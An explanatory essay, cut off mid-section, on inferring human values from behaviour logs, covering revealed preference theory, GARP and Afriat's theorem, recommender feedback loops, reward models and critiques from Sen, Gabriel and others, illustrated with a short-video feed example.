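# Learning human values from behaviour recorded by the systems that shape it

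## Revealed preferences and the systems that record them

Revealed preference is the idea, used by economists since 1938, that a person's choices among the available options show what that person prefers. Preferences can't be observed directly, but purchases and clicks are recorded, which gives anyone studying what people want a reason to start from what they did. Developers of AI systems make the same inference on a very large scale. They collect a behaviour log, the record of what a system showed people and what those people did in response, and use it to construct a training target, the quantity they train the system to increase.

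Economists usually study purchases made at prices they did not set. The company behind a video app, by contrast, picked the videos, designed the screen on which people watched them, and may have changed its viewers' tastes in the process. Its viewing log is evidence of what people value only under certain conditions, which economists studying purchases can mostly take for granted.

### Samuelson's proposal

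Economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods. They then gave up one assumption about utility after another, including that it could be measured, until they were left with a theory of the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another and feel no worse off. Paul Samuelson opened his 1938 article on the theory of consumer behaviour by arguing that the objections to utility applied to this theory too. If introspection cannot establish how utility behaves, many people will doubt that it can establish those rates. Economists had little reason to believe in the rates except that they led to plausible patterns of demand, so he thought the reasoning was circular.

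Paul Samuelson started from people's choices and required only that they be consistent with one another, a requirement now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys bundle A when they could have afforded a different bundle B, their choice reveals a preference for A over B, and they should then never buy B when they could have afforded A.

A shopper who buys only tea and coffee can break the axiom in two trips. In the first week, tea costs 1 per unit and coffee costs 2, and the shopper buys one unit of tea and two of coffee. In the second week, tea costs 2 per unit and coffee costs 1, and the shopper buys two units of tea and one of coffee.

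| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Week 2, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

Each week the shopper spent 5 on one bundle and passed over the other, which cost 4. In week 1 the leftover coin would have bought another unit of tea, so the shopper could have had (3, 1) but chose (1, 2). If the shopper likes having more, they must rank (1, 2) above (2, 1). By the same reasoning, the purchase in week 2 implies the reverse, so no fixed ranking of bundles produces both purchases.

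Now suppose that the purchases are swapped and the shopper has only 4 to spend each week. They buy (2, 1) in week 1 and (1, 2) in week 2, and the contradiction disappears. Each week the other bundle would have cost 5, more than the shopper had, so an observer can't infer from either purchase how the shopper ranks the two. A choice is informative only about the options that the chooser could have taken, and the observer has to know which options those were.

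### When choices fit a utility function

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, but a contradiction can run through a longer chain, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists therefore use a stronger condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It rules out any chain of purchases that leads back to its start if, in at least one link, the bundle passed over cost less than the one bought.

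GARP owes its importance to a result in Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964; published as a journal article in 1967). A utility function, in the modern sense, gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles that the person ranks higher. Any shopper who has a steady utility function and for whom more is better will satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the converse: if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase the best that the shopper could afford. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey of later results, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out that the assumption that more is better is essential. Without it, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

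The theorem comes with a recipe. For each purchase t, at prices p_t and with bundle x_t, one looks for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t, roughly the worth of one more coin at that moment, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of x_s at prices p_t − cost of x_t at prices p_t).

For the shopper who broke the axiom, the cost difference is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions, so the inequalities become u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2 and u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ_1 and λ_2 must be positive. For the shopper with 4 to spend, both differences are +1, and u_1 = u_2 = 0 with λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction then gives a utility function equal, up to a constant, to the smaller of (tea + 2 × coffee) and (2 × tea + coffee).

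That function is one of many that explain the two purchases. Tea multiplied by coffee explains them equally well, but the two functions disagree about bundles the shopper never faced. The constructed function gives (8, 1) a value of 10 and (3, 3) a value of 9, while the product gives them 8 and 9. So some utility function can explain any list of purchases that passes the test, but several incompatible ones may fit. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) gives economists ways to test purchase data for consistency, recover what the data imply about preferences, and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

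GARP is pass or fail, so Afriat also proposed a way to grade failures. His efficiency index is the largest share of the budget that can be counted without a contradiction, with the rest treated as waste. The tea and coffee shopper spent 5 each week. If only four fifths of that, 4, is counted, the bundle the shopper passed over no longer looks strictly cheaper and the contradiction disappears, so the index for these two purchases is 0.8.

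### What consistency leaves out

Economists long treated revealed preference as more than a test of whether choices are consistent. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on "true preference" in behavioural economics, the settled view before the 1980s was that people's preferences were consistent, did not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and showed up in their choices. On that view, preferences therefore measured a person's welfare, or how well that person's life goes. Two experiments make it hard to infer welfare from choices that pass the consistency test.

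Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, ran a version of the GARP test on a worm with 302 neurons. They held single worms in a tiny fluid channel, offered them a better and a worse species of bacteria in varying relative abundance, and measured how much of each the worms ate. The worms' choices satisfied the conditions for utility maximisation, and a utility function that economists commonly fit to human consumers described them well. Katzen and colleagues call this property technical rationality, and note that it implies neither reasoning well nor choosing what favours survival and reproduction. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, found that bar patrons well above the legal alcohol limit for driving satisfied GARP about as often as sober ones.

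Both results make sense because GARP compares choices only with other choices and takes no account of their consequences for the chooser. A person who consistently makes the same mistake therefore passes. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the case of a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her own employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average report that their employer's shares are less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who wants safety and believes this will pick the shares every time, violate no axiom, and end up with the riskier savings. Her choices reflect both a sensible wish and a false belief, which can't be told apart from the record of those choices alone.

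Beshears and colleagues do not conclude that choices are worthless as evidence. A ten-year-old who takes chocolate ice cream over vanilla has, in their view, revealed a legitimate preference, and ice cream parlours should cater to it. Their worry concerns certain circumstances in which choice and interest tend to separate: when people passively accept a default, when the options are complicated, when they have little experience to learn from, when someone is marketing to them, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. It is useful to keep two other notions apart from revealed preference here. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A considered preference is what they would want with adequate information, real alternatives and self-control. The worker with the employer's shares would presumably give up her choice on learning the risks, so her revealed and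 considered preferences differ. (Whether even a considered preference settles what is good for someone is a question for philosophers.)

### Engagement ranking, inverse reinforcement learning and ratings

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices came into AI by several routes, and the one that affects the most people is the recommender system. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines these systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, streaming services, shops and news sites. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can show people items without a query, which is part of its appeal, since nobody can search for a news event they have not heard of.

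To do this, the operator must guess what each person will like, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, trace that guess directly to Samuelson. Recommenders infer preferences from past behaviour, which makes them a form of revealed preference. Many operators once also used the ratings people gave items, a kind of stated preference, but according to Franklin and colleagues the industry has widely dropped such systems because they predicted behaviour less well. Commercial systems aim at behaviour itself, such as clicks, purchases and extra time on the platform. These measures of use are commonly called engagement.

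To rank items by engagement, an operator typically trains a model on the behaviour log to predict, for a given person and item, how likely each kind of response is. The operator then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the items with the highest totals. Suppose the model expects a viewer to watch one video for 20 seconds with a 5% chance of a "like", and another for 14 seconds with a 20% chance. If the operator counts a like as worth 60 seconds, the totals are 23 and 26, and the second video goes first. If a like is worth 20 seconds, the totals are 21 and 18, and the first video goes first. The model learns its predictions from people's behaviour, but the operator decides how many seconds a like is worth, which viewers' behaviour did not reveal.

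Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to Afriat's approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and train a system to maximise the total. In the inverse problem, a researcher describes a situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, and where each action leads, then records what a person does and searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, just as a constant utility function fits any shopping list, so the researcher has to add assumptions that exclude such uninformative answers.

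The researcher must also assume something about how the person chooses. Franklin and colleagues note two versions, one by Ng and Russell in 2000 that treats the person as rational, and one by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 that treats them as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and sometimes slip. For a single choice between A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the standard noisy rule is

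probability of choosing A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If a viewer picks a cooking video over a football video in 73 of 100 pairings, the rule puts the difference in reward between them at the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. This difference reflects what the viewer wants only if the rule correctly describes the mistakes the viewer makes when choosing.

Developers apply the same formula when they train the chatbots that many people now use daily. They have the chatbot write two answers to one question and ask a person which is better. They then fit a second model, usually called a reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score, with a gap that depends on how often people prefer it. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also collect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ordinary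 conversations. Picking the better of two answers is a choice between options, like a purchase, but a hired rater often judges an answer to somebody else's question and never finds out whether the advice worked.

An engagement ranker can succeed at its task by predicting the next click, whatever caused it. Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models are meant to infer what lies behind a choice, so it matters a good deal where the choices came from.

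### A short-video feed

In one example, an app plays short videos one at a time, full screen. When a video ends, the next one starts. The viewer can keep watching, swipe to skip, press "like", tap "not interested", or close the app. A log records each video's subject, length and place in the session, along with the seconds watched and any buttons pressed. Every night the operator retrains a ranking model on the log, using a training target based mainly on watch time, and the model picks the next day's videos.

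One viewer, Ruth, sees 100 videos in a week. Eighty are comedy clips, because people with histories like hers watched a lot of comedy, and twenty are bicycle repair lessons. She watches the comedy clips for 15 seconds on average and the repair lessons for 30.

| | Videos shown | Average seconds watched | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 80 | 15 | 20 minutes |
| Bicycle repair | 20 | 30 | 10 minutes |

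Ruth prefers comedy to bicycle repair two to one by total time, but prefers bicycle repair two to one by time per video. Both figures are calculated correctly from the same rows. They conflict because the feed, not Ruth, determined the mix of eighty comedy videos and twenty bicycle repair videos. Exposure is what a system shows people, and therefore what they can choose.

**The feed selects the options.** In the tea and coffee example, the observer knew the prices and the budget, so they knew exactly what the shopper had turned down. When Ruth swipes past a clip, she is turning it down for something she has not seen yet. If the app has never shown her a video about choral singing, her record has no row for it, and the observer can't tell whether she would have loved it or skipped it within a second.

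Selection can also reinforce itself. Suppose the operator used a crude rule that gave ten more places each week to whichever subject had collected more total time. Comedy now gets 90 videos and repair gets 10. Ruth still watches each comedy video for 15 seconds and each repair video for 30, so the log now has 22.5 minutes of comedy and 5 of repair. Her apparent preference for comedy has grown from 2:1 to 4.5:1 although she hasn't changed, and her total time in the app has fallen from 30 minutes to 27.5. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes the data that developers next train it on. Real ranking models are much better than this rule, and there are statistical corrections for uneven exposure, but they too have to work from rows that an earlier model selected.

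**The feed influences the moment of choice.** The next video starts by itself, so a viewer has to act to stop watching but not to continue. The best evidence that such defaults matter comes from a study by Beshears and colleagues of four American companies that changed how new employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. Three of the four firms added a large contribution of their own, so staying out was expensive. An analyst would have inferred from the old records alone that most new employees did not want to save, and from the new records alone that almost all of them did.

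Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for fifteen-second clips, where the stakes are trivial and the decision recurs every few moments, but the direction of the effect is still useful. If Ruth watches 30 minutes a week with automatic play and would watch 18 if each video needed a tap, both numbers reflect real behaviour, and the design causes the difference. Stray and colleagues make the wider point that the effects of social media depend on how an app displays content and which controls it offers, as well as on what the algorithm picks. Some researchers doubt that there is always a settled preference for a design to distort. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* briefly describes this dispute, in which one side holds that people construct preferences as they choose. If that is right, there may be no "true" number of minutes that Ruth would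 watch independent of any design.

**The feed can change what Ruth wants.** A changed taste stays with a person, unlike the effect of a default, which ends when the default is removed. If after six months of mostly comedy Ruth looks for comedy on other apps too, and has lost interest in her bicycle, the feed may have helped to produce the preference that its log records. This is called induced preference change. Franklin and colleagues argue that preference and behaviour cause each other, so a recommender that nudges people towards certain content can set off a runaway loop and shift what they want. Their paper is a call for research and does not measure how often this happens. Stray and colleagues describe the evidence on social media recommendation and polarisation as mixed, and note that it is difficult to separate a recommender's effects from what people do across several platforms at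 once.

Experimenters can deliberately change the preferences of simpler animals. Katzen and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reversed a worm's food preference by pairing the food it liked less with cocaine or methamphetamine. Once the new preference had settled, the worm's choices could be perfectly consistent, and a GARP test run only afterwards would not detect the drug's effect.

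Afriat's theorem requires one utility function to account for every purchase on the list. If the shopper who bought mostly coffee in week 1 and mostly tea in week 2 simply went off coffee in between, their choices were not irrational, and the observer was wrong to assume that their taste had stayed the same. The shopper's inconsistent purchases at least hint at a problem, but Ruth's log may not show any inconsistency. When her taste moves in the direction the feed is already pushing, each night's data agree slightly better with the last model's predictions, so to the operator the model appears to have learned what she likes.

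## Deciding what behaviour is evidence of

An operator who claims to know what Ruth likes, for example from the twenty minutes of comedy she watched in the first week, could mean several things. Each meaning needs different facts to support it, so the operator has to settle on one before choosing a training target.

| What the log stands for | The claim about Ruth | What the operator must add to the log |
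|---|---|---|
| Predicted choice | If the same feed plays another comedy clip, she will probably watch it | Nothing, while the feed stays the same |
| Preference | She ranks comedy above the other things she could have had | What she could have had, and what she believed about it |
| Considered preference | She would rank it there with adequate information, real alternatives and self-control | An account of how she would choose under those conditions |
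| Welfare | Watching comedy makes her life go better | A theory of what makes a life go well, and facts about hers outside the app |
| Values | Watching comedy serves something that matters to her | Her reasons |

Predicted choice is the easiest of these to check, because the operator can wait a day and compare the prediction with what happened. But a correct prediction is not a reason to show Ruth the clip, apart from whatever the operator earns by it. If the operator tells Ruth or a regulator that the feed gives viewers what they want, it is making a claim about preference, and accurate forecasts are not enough to establish that.

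The claims can favour different options. Suppose that at half past eleven one evening the app can play Ruth another comedy clip, play a repair lesson, or show a message suggesting that she stop for the night. Comedy has the longest predicted watch time, and she would probably pick it if she saw all three options together. But if she has to be up at six, and would have decided over dinner to stop at eleven, her considered preference is for the message, which is probably also better for her welfare. Now suppose that her sister is ill and Ruth looks every night for a funny clip to send her. Ruth thinks this matters, but neither watch time nor hours of sleep would measure it. The log would record the shared clip, and the operator would count it as engagement.

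*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a similar list for AI in general. It distinguishes systems that follow a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and informed), interests, or values. Viewers rarely give a feed instructions, so its operator chooses mostly among the last four. Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages: the data are available, economists have studied the method thoroughly, and a system that uses it can respond to events in real time. His doubts about the method draw on a long-running debate in economics and philosophy.

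### Choices made for other reasons

Much of that argument comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In a 1973 paper he used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Suppose two flatmates with a dirty kitchen each score the outcomes 4 if only the other cleans, 3 if both clean, 1 if neither does, and 0 for cleaning alone. If both follow a rule that flatmates clean, each gets 3 instead of the 1 they would get if both acted on their preferences. An observer who infers their preferences from their behaviour will wrongly conclude that each would rather help than leave the other to do it all.

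In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen then distinguished two ways in which people depart from self-interest. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's good or bad fortune affects how they themselves feel. They act from commitment when they follow a principle or keep a promise despite expecting to be worse off for it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, quotes his view that a choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", only one of which is the chooser's own welfare.

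Suppose a friend asks Ruth to watch an eleven-minute film of his daughter's recorder recital. She promises to, watches all of it and presses "like". The log records 660 seconds of viewing, her longest of the week, which gives good statistical grounds for a ranking model trained on watch time to recommend her more recorder music.

An economist could reply that Ruth preferred keeping her promise to breaking it. That is a legitimate use of the word, but if preferences include everything that can move a person to act, satisfying them doesn't necessarily make the person's life better, and the operator needs a separate argument to show that it does.

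Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as goals, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would take a particular apple from a basket of two, but politely takes nothing when that apple is the only one left. Her behaviour is not odd, but it violates the weak axiom because adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing.

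One reply is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one, so the contradiction disappears. Sen thought this hopeless as a general policy, because if an option's description changes with every menu, no option appears on two menus and the test has nothing to compare. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013), a note on Sen's article, questions his claim that every formal consistency condition has exceptions, but supports his view that such a condition is justified only under some assumptions about preference.

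People can also learn about an option from the others offered with it. In an old example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, a diner choosing between chicken and steak orders chicken, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves frog's legs. Presumably the diner infers that a kitchen that makes frog's legs can cook a good steak. Ruth may likewise skip a health video between two prank clips but watch it after a news report, because she judges it partly by the videos around it. The operator chose those videos, but if it logs only which video it showed her and how long she watched, it loses the information that explains the difference.

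### What Ruth believed, and what she had got used to

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long objected that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An observer can therefore infer a preference from a choice only if they already know what the chooser believed. The worker with her employer's shares was one example, and a feed can produce others more easily.

Suppose a genuine repair lesson is worth 6 to Ruth, a comedy clip is worth 4, and an advertisement disguised as a lesson is worth nothing. The app has shown her many of these advertisements, and she now thinks a video labelled "repair" has an even chance of being one. Its expected worth to her is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so she picks comedy. The log records that she chose comedy over repair, although she values a genuine repair lesson more. If the operator labelled its advertisements, she would switch to repair lessons with no change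 in her tastes.

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends revealed preference, accepts part of this objection. She argues that economists need to know enough about a person's mind to say which options that person is choosing between, but that once they have described the options properly, they can still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. Ruth's choice then correctly reveals that she prefers a comedy clip to a gamble between a lesson and an advertisement. This approach is demanding for the operator, which would have to record what Ruth expected from each label. She expects so little because of the operator's own advertisements.

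Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes another way choices can mislead. On Elster's account, people stop wanting what they cannot have, often without noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Their contentment with their options is therefore poor evidence that the options are good. Gabriel makes the same point by citing Sen, who wrote in 1999 that a person with few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone luckier. Gabriel worries that a system trained on such preferences would act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

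A feed without choral singing is a much milder deprivation, but the structure is similar. If Ruth once sang in a choir, never sees one in the app and gradually stops thinking about it, her log will look like that of a person who never cared for singing. She might instead have grown tired of it, as she is entitled to. Her skips and watch times don't distinguish the two histories, and in both the operator decided what the app showed her.

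### What defenders of choice can say

None of this makes choices useless as evidence, and the people who rely on them have reasons that are easy to underrate.

Anybody can tell a survey that they love documentaries, but choosing one means giving up money, time or another option, so choices are hard to fake. Ruth gave up half an hour, which is some evidence of what she values. How strong that evidence is depends on who decided how much effort watching would take. Twelve of her 30 minutes happened only because the next video started by itself, so in the moment they were worth less to her than the effort of tapping to start it. An operator who wants evidence that is hard to fake would do better with behaviour that takes effort and that the operator has not made easier, such as typing the name of a channel into the search box.

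A second defence is that if choices don't show what is good for people, somebody else has to say what is, and that somebody may be ignorant, bossy or self-interested. This worry is serious, especially when the somebody is a company that profits from the answer. An operator that hid the comedy because it had decided that Ruth ought to be mending her bicycle would be hard to defend. But the argument is that outsiders should leave a person's choices alone, and the operator is already involved in every one of them. It picked the eighty comedy clips, so deferring to the log means deferring partly to its own earlier decisions. The worry about paternalism does support giving Ruth more say, for example by letting her set an hour at which the feed stops.

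The most radical defence is that choices have no underlying preferences for us to misread. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, the older theory held that people choose what they prefer, whereas revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing them. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have defended that reading, arguing that economics is about choices and doesn't need psychological evidence. Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, warns against saying that a person picked A because it had the higher utility, since in his view A is assigned the higher utility because the person picks it.

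This is a sensible discipline for forecasting demand, but it doesn't help an operator justify a feed. If "Ruth prefers comedy" means only that she chooses it, then "we show people what they prefer" means only that the operator shows people what they choose when offered it. Samuelson himself kept demand theory separate from welfare economics. *Our Main Influences*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's guide to its sources, quotes his 1938 remark that nothing in his article touched on welfare economics, except by revealing confusion in the traditional theory. Ruth also chooses differently with automatic play than without it, and a theory that equates preference with a pattern of choice gives no reason to favour the pattern the operator happened to record.

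### Letting only some choices count

Economists have tried to keep treating choice as authoritative while admitting that people choose differently in different circumstances. The best-known attempt is Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009). They pointed out in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* that standard economics assumes choice does not vary with "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation such as the time of day or which option is the default. Their criterion drops that assumption. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

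Suppose that the app sometimes lets Ruth pick from a menu, and that she picks as follows.

| On the menu | Afternoon | Late at night |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, repair | Repair | Comedy |
| Comedy, poker | Comedy | Comedy |
| Repair, poker | Repair | Repair |
| All three | Repair | Comedy |

She never picks poker when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. The criterion does not rank comedy against repair, because she picks one in the afternoon and the other at night. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, the criterion never produces a circular ranking and draws the most distinctions of any criterion that never overrules choice. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the general approach, arguing that it makes no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

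Ranking comedy against repair requires leaving out some of Ruth's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but call for them to be principled. If the operator drops the choices she made late at night because she was tired, repair ranks higher. Comedy ranks higher if it instead drops her afternoon choices, perhaps because she was at work and only half attending. Both reasons sound plausible, but an operator that sells most of its advertising in the evening has an incentive to find the second more convincing. A rule for exclusions would be more credible if Ruth or an outside body fixed it before anyone knew its effect on revenue.

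The criterion has two further limits when applied to logs. Because "never" is strict, a single stray tap on poker among a thousand menus would undo a ranking, and real logs contain many such taps. The criterion also never overrules choice, so it can't correct a mistake that a person makes under every condition. If Ruth distrusts the "repair" label at all hours, comedy ranks unambiguously higher.

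Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to all of these corrections. Some economists exclude choices that people make under distorting conditions, and others "launder" preferences by correcting them for biases, which is close to asking for considered preferences. The idea of preference, they argue, can't settle which conditions are distorting or how much information is full information, because these are questions about what is good for people. That seems right. It isn't a reason to give up on corrections, but it does mean that an operator who reports its viewers' "true preferences" has made ethical judgements in the calculation and should say which.

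### From preferences to values

AI researchers have inherited this argument along with the methods. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers still rely heavily on preferences inferred from people's choices or clicks, although there is an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, make the same criticism of recommender systems. Many users deplore the outrage in their feeds but engage with it anyway, perhaps because they underestimate how it harms them over time or see no alternative. Some preferences also go unrecorded because people are never offered a choice that would reveal them, as may happen with a viewer who cares that public debate goes well.

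Gabriel considers what could go wrong with each goal on his list. Besides adapting to bad circumstances, people want things that harm them, and they want things for other people that those people would hate, such as failure. Using informed preferences deals with some mistakes, but only by applying a corrective filter to what the system observes, and a rational, well-informed person can still want something cruel. Interests are more promising, since people broadly agree that things like health, shelter and relationships are important. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and that doesn't entitle them to do it. Gabriel ends with values, by which he means principles that rest on judgements about what is good or right. They can combine the other goals, for instance by letting people direct a system as they wish unless that harms someone else. He acknowledges that this leaves open which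 principles to use and who should choose them. He thinks no amount of behavioural data will settle those questions, because people can be mistaken both in what they do and in what they believe.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the use of preference as the basic unit for representing human values. They call preference a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Thick concepts, such as beauty, humour or health, describe a thing as well as praising it, and people usually work out their preferences from them. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a person evaluates the options on several counts, combines those evaluations where they can, and then decides.

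Suppose Ruth rates a comedy clip 8 for relaxation and 1 for learning, and a repair lesson 3 and 7. On a weekday evening she gives relaxation a weight of 0.8 and learning 0.2, so the clip scores 6.6 and the lesson 3.8. On Saturday morning the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the clip scores 3.1 and the lesson 5.8. Her ratings are the same on both days. A model that learns one score per video from her whole log, most of which she created in the evenings, will keep offering her comedy on Saturday morning, and it will have no way to represent the change in weights that makes this wrong.

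The middle step sometimes fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. A person may think neither is better, yet not regard them as equal. A reward function must score one higher or score them equally. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference, so the difficulty also arises in people's actual choices.

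Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost and a single score can represent the result. They see a problem when a system acts across many settings and over a long time, as a personal assistant would. A feed that Ruth uses from breakfast to midnight for several years is more like the assistant than the grocery order. For such systems, they propose replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to the system's role, such as what a good assistant would do, and they say the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. (For a feed, the model might be a good librarian or newspaper editor.) Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research agenda, with brief arguments for a wide range of claims, and don't claim to have proved any of them.

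Role standards would quickly settle some questions about Ruth's feed. For example, a good librarian doesn't disguise advertisements as lessons. These standards would help less in choosing between comedy and repair, where a librarian would need to know what Ruth wanted. Somebody also has to convene the negotiation. Li points out that this leaves the community to state its own values, and that the result may depend on whether it has the means to do so.

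Another proposal is to ask people for their reasons directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental", which excludes wanting money in order to buy something else. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, and gets answers such as whether the reply is kind or supportive. A poll on the same question would collect votes for one outcome or the other, and an open text box would collect slogans.

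Edelman and colleagues treat this as an early example of what they call thick models of value, which limit what can count as a value without saying which values to hold. They argue that revealed preferences don't distinguish a person who puts career before relationships out of ambition from one who does so under social pressure. An interview might reveal the motive. It might also show that Ruth's favourite videos are the ones that leave her with something to try with her hands, which a count of her comedy and repair minutes would not show. An operator who knew this could suggest pottery, which she has never seen in the app. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They also warn that in long conversations with an AI system people may accept whatever it suggests, and an interview by a language model could have the same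 problem.

### Preferences about preferences

A more modest approach keeps the language of preference but adds meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Sen had already suggested in *Rational Fools* that a single ranking was too poor a description of a person, and that economists needed rankings of rankings. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this idea to recommenders. Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who dislikes exercise and wishes they didn't has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty hatred. Two viewers with identical watch times may have completely different meta-preferences.

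They distinguish this from wanting one's tastes to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how a change comes about, and may welcome a taste they acquired by study but resent the same taste if somebody engineered it. So a recommender that never altered anybody's preferences would not be ideal either. It would not help him come to like mushrooms, or help Ruth if she hopes to become someone who rebuilds wheels.

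Ashton and Franklin suggest asking viewers. If an operator could predict how a video would affect a viewer's tastes, it could get the viewer's consent beforehand, much as film classifications warn people about content. It could also tell viewers what it has inferred about them. A person who learns that the system has inferred that they love 1970s musicals can say whether that is right, and if it isn't, the system can treat the evening that led to the inference as an anomaly. Similarly, Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders built on language models that would describe each user's preferences in a form the user can read and correct.

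All this relies on meta-preferences staying the same while preferences change. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are the more stable of the two. A fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. They offer no measurements, and they acknowledge that the idea could fail. A recommender could first change Ruth's meta-preferences until she was glad to be someone who watches comedy all evening, and she would then approve of everything it did afterwards. They say that nobody knows how easy that would be.

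## Correcting for what people were shown

An earlier version of an operator's own model chose most of the items recorded in its log. So whatever the operator wants the log to represent, it first has to estimate what people would have done if it had shown them something else. Statisticians have a standard method for this, which works well if the operator kept the right records and chose some of the items at random.

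### How a ranking distorts its own log

If a recommender starts by underestimating how much viewers like choral singing, it won't show them any, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the estimate. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because the system shows the videos and viewers skip them. The remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates.

An item's position in a list also affects how many clicks it gets. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated people choosing from ranked lists and approximated the observed fall in clicks by raising an item's position to the power −0.8. This gives 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.28 for fifth. At that rate, a repair lesson that got 40 clicks in fifth place would have got about 145 in first. It would therefore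 be more attractive than a comedy clip that got 100 clicks in first place, but an operator who trains on raw clicks will conclude the opposite, keep the comedy clip on top, and collect more of the same misleading evidence the next day.

An item's clicks also depend on the items shown beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure, where a system shows some items more often than others, from competition, where some items tend to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives. Suppose viewers pick a repair lesson 40% of the time when it appears beside a dull clip, but 10% of the time when it appears beside the week's most popular clip. An operator could show the lesson as often as any other video and still underrate it by always pairing it with the popular clip.

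### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Suppose an app has 1,000 viewers who like cooking and 1,000 who don't. The cooking fans click on a cooking video 30% of the time and the others 5%, but the operator doesn't know these rates. Its current model shows the video to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, choosing at random within each group.

| | Viewers | Chance of seeing the video | Saw it | Clicked | Clicks ÷ chance |
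|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 270 | 300 |
| Others | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 5 | 50 |
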